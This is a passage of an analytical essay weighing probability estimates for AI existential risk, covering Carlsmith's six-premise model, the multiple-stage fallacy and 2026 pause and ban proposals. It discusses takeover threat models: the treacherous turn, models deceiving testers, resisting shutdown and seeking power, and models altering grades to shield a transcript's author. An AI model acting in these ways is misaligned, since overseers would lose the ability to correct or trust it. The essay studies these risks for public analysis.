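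His version of the slogan also describes a different event. When people die of old age one at a time, their children and grandchildren live on, but if a superintelligence kills everyone at once, nobody is left. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström criticises the paper for concluding that the gains outweigh "even a fairly large risk of total disaster".

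## Whether the step from possible to probable can be filled

Both of Bostrom's theses could be true in a world where AI never seriously harms anyone. People there might build only machines without long-range goals, or give their machines good goals, or notice mistakes and fix them. To conclude from the theses that disaster has a high probability, someone must also argue that people will build AI that pursues long-range goals, that training will often give it the wrong ones, that nobody will correct the errors in time, and that people will then lose control for good.

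### Goals that somebody has to supply

Bales and colleagues point out that both theses assume AI systems will be agents with goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) outlines the usual argument, which opens with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be "goal-directed". The outline supports this claim by saying that goal-directed systems are likely to be economically valuable and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it. It also cites arguments like Omohundro's about the machine that wastes its money travelling in circles. The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees, arguing that people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind and would do better to.

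Companies now sell AI agents, so they have mostly ignored Drexler's advice. That fills only part of the gap between possible and probable, because an agent that books a flight needs a goal that lasts only a few minutes. It has about as much reason to seize power as a chess robot whose only goal is to win its current game.

The claim that the goals will be wrong also needs its own support. Human intentions, training data and technical limits will all shape an AI's goals. Bales and colleagues say that if there are strong reasons to expect essentially arbitrary goals despite these influences, someone should state those reasons more clearly. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to do so the following year with their account of training. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments they survey as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". That is a reasonable standard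 for a survey, but it leaves open how probable the conclusions are.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written while he worked at Bostrom's institute, Adamczewski looked for the premise that had originally made catastrophe seem likely. The premise, which he found in *Superintelligence*, was that AI's abilities would jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. The hard takeoff of the early texts is an extreme case of such a jump, and neither thesis covers how fast AI's abilities would rise.

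Much of the book's eighth chapter is harder to defend without the jump. If many projects improve at a similar pace, no single machine is likely to get far enough ahead to control the world. Developers can also learn by trial and error. The treacherous turn becomes less likely too, because a machine that hides its bad goals perfectly would probably have had clumsier predecessors that were caught trying to hide theirs.

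By 2019 Christiano and Grace had dropped the jump from their arguments. As Adamczewski describes their view, people deploy AI throughout the economy before they have worked out how to give it the right goals, and human values gradually lose their influence over the future. No single machine has to outclass all the others, so long as the machines together outclass people. Bales and colleagues mention two ways machines could gain power without a jump. Software is easy to copy, so capable AIs could become very numerous, and people might hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones.

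The newer argument assumes less about speed, but its conclusion is weaker. Adamczewski found that its supporters had developed it in less detail than Bostrom had developed his, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the result would count as an existential catastrophe. They also had to explain why people wouldn't fix the problem while the machines were still weak. In the essay's online discussion, one reader suggested that an early system might be hard to fix but useful enough to keep. Another imagined years or decades of worsening accidents, each followed by a bitter political row, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up. This reader was still fairly confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough.

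*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* questions how much the arguments changed, because gradual progress can still be very fast. An AI whose abilities doubled every week would never make a sudden jump, but after ten weeks its abilities would be about 1,000 times as great. People would have little more time to react than in a hard takeoff.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. His comment is quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a hard takeoff). One reply is that behaviour can change abruptly while ability rises smoothly. Several generations of AI might want to take over but hold back because they see that they would fail, until the first one that could succeed acts. This is coherent, but it requires developers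 to miss the scheming in every earlier generation, so any estimate of the risk depends largely on how likely they are to miss it.

### An estimate in six steps

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The paper sets out a complete argument for catastrophe that does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and it gives each premise a probability.

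His argument covers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would do for them.

Others have since assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. Soares did so in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, though he chose his figures quickly and had a slightly different class of AI in mind. In 2023, superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, did the same for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

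| Premise | What it claims | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Incentives | They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
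| Damage | Some systems in use will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | | about 5% | about 69% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith's calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

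or about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had always treated the number as unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and with whatever considerations were on his mind, and when he tried low and high values for all the premises, the answer ran from about 1% to about 40%.

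Bostrom's two theses support only part of the argument. Instrumental convergence supports the premises about difficulty and damage. Orthogonality helps answer people who hope that any superintelligence would create a good future after taking control from humans. The other premises concern economics, engineering and politics.

Carlsmith gives difficulty a probability of only 40% because a system can be safe in practice without perfect goals, as long as it avoids seeking power in the situations it will actually meet. He thinks developers might make a lot of progress by training hard against any power-seeking they can observe, and that ordinary tests would expose many of the remaining problems unless the system was deceiving its testers.

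Carlsmith's estimates for damage and disempowerment depend on how people respond to accidents. He sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human power. Soares thinks few systems would do that much damage without going further, since an AI able to do it would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also doubts that people would learn from a warning. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and predicts that it won't lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. If governments can't stop a few academics, he sees little reason to expect them to stop an industry with enormous profits at stake.

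Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but he pointed out that people did react to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. If a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computer clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought an accident of that size was unlikely, because the AI would have to be powerful enough to kill millions but too weak to kill everyone.

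The estimate for disempowerment also depends on how badly an AI would want power, a question Thorstad raises. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare a power-seeking AI to a country that wants power but doesn't obliterate its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live there. The comparison applies only if the AI has some similar concern for people.

The table shows more clearly than the theses where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the premises about feasibility, incentives and difficulty. Their overall estimate was far lower because they expected people to contain the damage and were much less sure that humanity losing power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this last question as largely ethical and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Even with his 95% for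 that premise, the superforecasters' overall estimate would have been only 0.5%.

### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Small changes to the probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his premises make a large difference to their product. Adding ten percentage points to every premise except the last raises the product from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from the same premises lowers it to just under 2%. Hardly anyone could justify choosing 40% over 50% for how hard it will be to build safe AI, so the result can't be more precise than that range.

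Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that estimates of this kind also tend to be too low. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while traders on prediction markets put it at 74%.

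Yudkowsky argues that forecasters who break an outcome into a list of stages make three mistakes. They don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. They forget that the outcome can happen without every stage on the list. They also avoid assigning probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list makes almost anything look improbable.

Failing to update on earlier failures can make an estimate of disaster much too low. Suppose disaster requires three failures in a row, and that governments and companies are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each failure has a 10% chance if they are competent and a 90% chance if they aren't. Each therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But all three failures depend on the same competence, so the true chance is 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³, or 36.5%, nearly three times as high. Someone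 who has imagined two failures should strongly suspect that governments and companies are incompetent, and should put the chance of the third at almost 90%.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In a reply under Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that his probabilities were all conditional on the earlier stages and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is fair, because one surprising election isn't enough to tell how often the method fails, and some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery.

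Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith. He argues that if a forecaster is "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps, the answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this and put a three-premise version in an appendix. It gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, which is again about 5%. If the format alone were responsible, halving the number of steps should have made the answer eight times as high. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith admits that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he almost certainly remembered the answer they gave.

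Soares put the premises of the three-premise version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower figure, and it came to 69%, so the format may have lowered his estimate by eight percentage points. His estimate and Carlsmith's differ by 64 points on the same six premises, and Soares himself says that they must disagree about the substance.

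The superforecasters put the overall probability at 1%, but multiplying their median estimates for the separate premises gives only 0.2%, a fifth of that. Yudkowsky would predict this gap, though part of it may arise because the median forecaster on one premise need not be the median forecaster on the next. Even if their estimate were corrected upward by a factor of five, it would remain well below Carlsmith's later figure.

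The same method can produce a pessimistic estimate. Soares imagines someone who thinks humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Multiplying chances of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive even if one or more of these conditions failed. If they had a 40% chance of surviving in those cases, the overall chance would be 53.5% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4).

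Soares argued that forecasters should try both versions and explain why the answers differ. A list of alternative routes to disaster has the opposite bias, as the title *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If six independent routes each have a 20% chance of happening, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them happens.

The format probably pushes estimates down, but it doesn't force anyone towards the middle. Thorstad also reviewed Carlsmith's report and arrived at 0.00002%, mainly because he gave the difficulty premise 0.1% and the disempowerment premise 0.5%. The estimates differ so much because people disagree about how hard it is to train safe systems and whether anyone will react to warnings, and a better way of combining the numbers wouldn't settle either question.

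The gap between possible and probable can therefore be filled without extreme views. Someone who now regards feasibility and incentives as settled, and keeps the rest of Carlsmith's 2021 figures, gets a risk of about 10%. Goertzel's "highly likely" is much harder to reach. Six equally probable premises would each need a probability of about 98% for their product to be 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their premises depend on one another, so that anyone who accepts the first few should be nearly certain of the rest. They would then need strong evidence for that dependence.

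### Evidence from trained systems

Yudkowsky's tank story may never have happened, but researchers have since produced the same kind of error on purpose. Bales and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which an AI learned to collect virtual apples, avoid monsters, and pick up shields for protection. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this was now a waste of effort.

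The designers of the game-playing AIs that went round in circles had rewarded the wrong thing. The shield collector shows that a system can learn something unwanted even when its designers reward what they want, because training never covers every situation. This is direct evidence for the premise about difficulty. Anthropic's finding that models changed the grades they gave to spare a transcript's author from punishment also supports that premise, and those models were much more capable than the shield collector.

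Neither result involves a system seeking power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's premises and separates the claim that some capable systems will develop the wrong goals from the claim that some of these systems will seek power to achieve them. The system that collected shields is evidence for at most the first claim. It did so openly, and anyone watching could see the mistake.

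An AI system may not have a goal. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith mentions squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter but don't take every other step that might help them survive it. A system could have many useful habits like that without working out that power would serve its purposes. Soares doubts that such a system could design advanced technology. He argues that an AI trained to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme would spend most of its effort on atoms that don't matter. To design something that works, it has to concentrate on the few that do, and he counts that as planning towards an objective. If he is right, the most useful systems will also be the ones to which instrumental convergence applies.

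Researchers can test for power-seeking more directly by giving a model a task and then telling it that they are about to switch it off. If the model blocks the shutdown, that is some evidence for the premise about damage. But the model might be following an instruction to finish the task too literally, so a good experiment must also test what happens when the instructions say that shutdown is fine. Even if the model still resisted, that would not show that it wanted power over people or could get it.

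A test in which a model lets people switch it off is less informative than one in which it resists, because a dangerous model might cooperate until it is powerful enough to resist successfully (the "treacherous turn"). Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a dangerous model would resist in the test 30% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time. Resistance would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to 88%, while compliance would lower it only to 15%.

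Those figures depend on how often safe models resist. If clumsy instructions make safe models resist 20% of the time, a model that resists has only a 27% chance of being dangerous. A dramatic result from a badly designed test should therefore change anyone's estimate very little.

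## What each version of the claim tells people to do

A change in someone's estimate of the risk matters only if it changes what they should do. The council with the doubtful bridge had two options, so it needed to know only whether the chance of collapse was above 1 in 500. People deciding what to do about advanced AI have at least three options: build it now, do safety research first, or halt.

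### When each option is best

Suppose that building now is worth 1 if it goes well and −100 if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *p*. Doing safety research first delays the benefits, so success is worth only 0.9, but the research cuts *p* by 80%. Halting is worth 0. All these values are invented. On average, the options are worth:

Build now: (1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 1 − 101*p*

Research first: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2*p*) − 100 × 0.2*p* = 0.9 − 20.18*p*

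Halt: 0

Doing research first is better than building now when *p* is above about 0.12%, and halting is better than doing research first when *p* is above about 4.5%. If the research cuts *p* by only 20%, these thresholds become about 0.5% and 1.1%. If it cuts *p* by less than about 10%, doing research first is never the best choice.

| *p* | Build now | Research first (cuts *p* by 80%) | Research first (cuts *p* by 20%) | Best choice |
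|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Build now |
| 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 | Research if it works well, otherwise build |
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.09 | Research first |
| 3% | −2.03 | 0.29 | −1.52 | Research if it works well, otherwise halt |
| 10% | −9.10 | −1.12 | −7.17 | Halt |

The claim that AI could in principle cause a catastrophe is consistent with every row of the table, so it can't help anyone choose among them. Armstrong's warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals has the same limit. It is a reason to investigate the risk, but not a basis for deciding how much delay to accept.

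A probability estimate can be quite vague and still be useful. If research works well, someone who knows only that *p* is between 0.2% and 3% should do research first, even though the top of that range is fifteen times the bottom. Above 5%, the best choice here is to halt, whether the risk is 20% or 90%.

The thresholds, like Yudkowsky's 2001 arithmetic, depend on how bad the imagined catastrophe is. If the catastrophe had a value of −1,000, each threshold would fall to about a tenth of its current level.

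Halting is worth 0 only if everybody halts. Suppose that an attempt to halt might fail, and that if it did, somebody else would build at once with the full risk. When *p* is 10%, attempting to halt is better than doing research first only if the attempt's chance of success is above about 88%. If research cuts the risk by only 20%, a 21% chance of success is enough. Two people who agree on the size of the danger can therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about safety research or politics.

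### The advice of 2001

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a halt had almost no chance of success. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks three policies with a plus or a minus. It gives a minus to regulation and to relinquishment, which meant giving up the technology altogether, and a plus to "selective support", which meant picking the technology one likes and speeding it up.

The computer scientist Bill Joy had made the case for relinquishment in an article the previous year, writing that "we" must give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would still keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then small groups, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide halt should first get the world to give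 up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

He also worried that fear would lead people to choose badly. Instead of accepting a definite 20% risk of extinction, they might prefer an option with a supposed 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. That option sounds better because it offers some hope of complete safety, but its overall risk is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

He expected politicians to choose regulations that sounded strict, such as unbreakable laws built into the machine, over regulations that worked. He compared a law requiring Friendly AI to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks well organised, and a court can't tell the difference. He conceded that a review board might help if at least one leading project was even less competent than the board, but preferred informal pressure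 from people who understood the subject.

He recommended building Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough. More computing power makes AI easier to build, he argued, but doesn't obviously make it easier to make Friendly, so waiting would favour careless projects. The institute, which later became known for wanting to stop AI, was therefore asking people to help it build AI sooner. This advice favoured the institute's own project and relied on his optimistic view that making an AI Friendly would take little extra work. So far, his argument about the hacker in the basement has proved weaker than he expected, because a few companies with enormous budgets build the most advanced systems. A halt would initially have to bind far fewer people than he assumed.

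### Five theses and what they leave out

Bostrom's two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, yield advice only when combined with other claims. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) adds three: that a sufficiently smart AI will start an intelligence explosion, that human values are complex, and that they are fragile. MIRI illustrates fragility with a phone number, since dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to its owner.

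MIRI then draws two intermediate conclusions, which it calls lemmas. The first is that programmers should have a self-improving AI work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better, rather than give it a list of nice-sounding goals. The second is that a Friendly AI is possible but needs a lot of extra work, partly because its goals have to survive perhaps a billion rounds of self-modification.

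MIRI gives advice only at this point. It says researchers should start the basic work as early as possible, and that a careful project needs some advantage over careless ones so that it finishes first. The advice to start early doesn't depend on knowing when advanced AI will arrive. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, Yudkowsky said that nobody could give a date, and that Fermi had thought useful nuclear power was 50 years away only two years before he started his reactor. If a breakthrough can come with so little warning, it makes sense to start slow research early.

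The second part depends on the assumption that somebody will build the AI no matter what careful people do, which isn't one of the five theses. Without that assumption, the theses support a halt at least as well as a race to finish first. The theses also don't include probabilities, but the advice holds only if the danger is large enough to justify the work.

MIRI later gave very different advice without abandoning either of the Oxford theses. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, says that until about 2023 people in AI safety thought a global pause had little chance, and that they became more hopeful after ChatGPT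 drew public attention. In the example, a better chance of success makes trying to halt more attractive even if *p* stays the same. Less faith in safety research has the same effect, and MIRI had lost much of its faith by then.

### What readers of *Superintelligence* did

Bostrom's hedged book had some powerful readers. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he promised the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects that summer. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In December 2015 he and Musk helped found OpenAI, which set out to build general AI.

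The book was clearly influential, but its readers acted in different ways. Within a year, Musk funded safety research and helped start a new AI developer. Someone can consistently do both if they think that advanced AI is dangerous and that others will build it anyway. The Singularity Institute had planned in 2001 to do both.

The book's qualifiers are much harder to credit with any of this. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, machine learning was improving quickly, and Stephen Hawking and three other scientists had warned about superintelligent machines in a newspaper two months before the book came out. Goertzel found most of the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's blunter writing, which had been available for years and had attracted far less money. That suggests the book had some advantage, but the advantage could have come from its author being an Oxford professor,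 its university press or its timing rather than from its qualifiers.

Some readers may have acted on a stronger claim than the one Bostrom made. Bostrom had only called catastrophe a "plausible default outcome". In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, though he didn't say how large the threat was.

Blunt claims have attracted attention too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that the 2025 book won praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. They chose these examples themselves, and the examples show that people noticed the book, not that it changed a policy. Bluntness can also help with fundraising. Scott Alexander writes in his review on Astral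 Codex Ten that when he was making grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI what it had that better-connected groups lacked, and MIRI answered "moral clarity".

### Slowing down or stopping in 2026

Calls to slow down now come from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. This warning is about as vague as Bostrom's wording, but the request is specific: the US government should support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. A hedged claim is enough to justify this request because developing the tools would be far less disruptive than a halt and would keep the option of one open.

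Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. He objects to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on how people build AI and the right choices can make the risks very small.

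Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. In terms of the example, he doubts that a halt would succeed, values AI's benefits highly, and expects research to cut *p* sharply. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Someone with his views on the other questions could oppose a halt even if *p* were well above 5%, so his opposition doesn't imply that he thinks the danger is slight.

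His most concrete proposal is a waiting period before companies can use a much more capable model to help improve future ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has committed to only 14 days. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These fixes are useful, but they don't show whether the next model will have the right goals.

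Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not be enough, and he thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of AI remain before people lose control, six 14-day waits would delay disaster by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's recommended wait would delay it by 12 to 18 months. The calculation assumes that nobody uses the time to make the machines safer, which Amodei hopes they will do, though two weeks is very little time for that.

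Yudkowsky and Soares want development to halt. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would make much of that advice law. According to the official summary, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has safety rules in place, and set prison sentences of up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek a worldwide ban.

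The summary's definition of superintelligence has two parts. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, and the other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither part depends on a system's goals, so the bill's supporters don't need to show that those goals will probably be bad. But the ban would also cover a system with good goals, and perhaps one that only equals people at many kinds of work.

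Supporters of a ban on artificial superintelligence justify it with claims of very different strength. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". A Google DeepMind engineer calls existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The engineer's claim supports a ban much better, but the researcher's claim was enough for him to support one too. He presumably has some idea of how likely "extremely wrong" is, but readers have to guess it.

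Opponents can leave out probabilities too. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, help science and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Halting would sacrifice these benefits. But the example values them at 1 and catastrophe at −100, so judging a ban requires an estimate of how likely each outcome is.

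A single company can also stop without waiting for a law. Alexander disagrees that companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do. He would rather work for a global pause while preparing in case it fails. If the race continued, careful companies would keep their lead and use it for safety research at the last moment, which a company that had already stopped could not do because it would have no lead.

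Geoffrey Irving thinks this attacks too weak a version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he defends a pause that ends if others don't join it, with staff moving to safety work and products in the meantime. This changes the answer in the example a great deal, because a company that can return to doing research first when a halt fails loses almost nothing by trying. When *p* is 10%, even a small chance of success then makes the attempt worthwhile. Alexander's side would reply that losing the lead matters and the example leaves it out.

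### How people read hedged warnings

Psychologists have tested how people interpret words such as "likely", mostly with warnings about climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100% and "very likely" as 90–100%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries eight sentences from one of the panel's reports and asked what probability the authors meant. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reports that the answers were closer to 50% than the authors intended.

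So people read "very likely" as a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" as a higher one. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, reports that giving people the panel's table for converting the terms to probabilities improved their answers only slightly, and that some people put the terms in the wrong order.

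If people read warnings about AI in the same way, hedged words could cause too much alarm as well as too little. In the example, someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% instead of 95% still chooses to halt. But if an author means 1% by "very unlikely" and a reader takes it to mean 15%, the reader will choose to halt when the author would have recommended research. Even a reader who knows that the panel defines "very unlikely" as 0–10% can't choose, because each of the three options is best for some values of *p* in that range.

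Numbers help readers interpret probability terms most when they appear next to the words. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the probability terms that American intelligence agencies use on 924 participants. When the number appeared in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", people's interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Putting the numbers behind a link or in a pop-up did not help much.

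Authors may avoid numbers because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, using topics that included climate change and immigration. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly. In a follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a general statement that uncertainty existed made information seem less trustworthy, more so than a numerical range did. The general statement lowered trust in the source in only one of the two studies.

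Older results are less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of environmental health risks in which about a third of participants thought discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40% thought the government wasn't telling the truth.

None of these experiments used warnings about AI. Most of the work on trust also concerned measured or calculated figures, whereas a range for the risk from AI rests largely on personal judgement, so readers might trust Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% less than a range for last year's migration. Still, the general statement of uncertainty, which did worst in the follow-up, is close to Bostrom's warning in his preface that many of his points were probably wrong.
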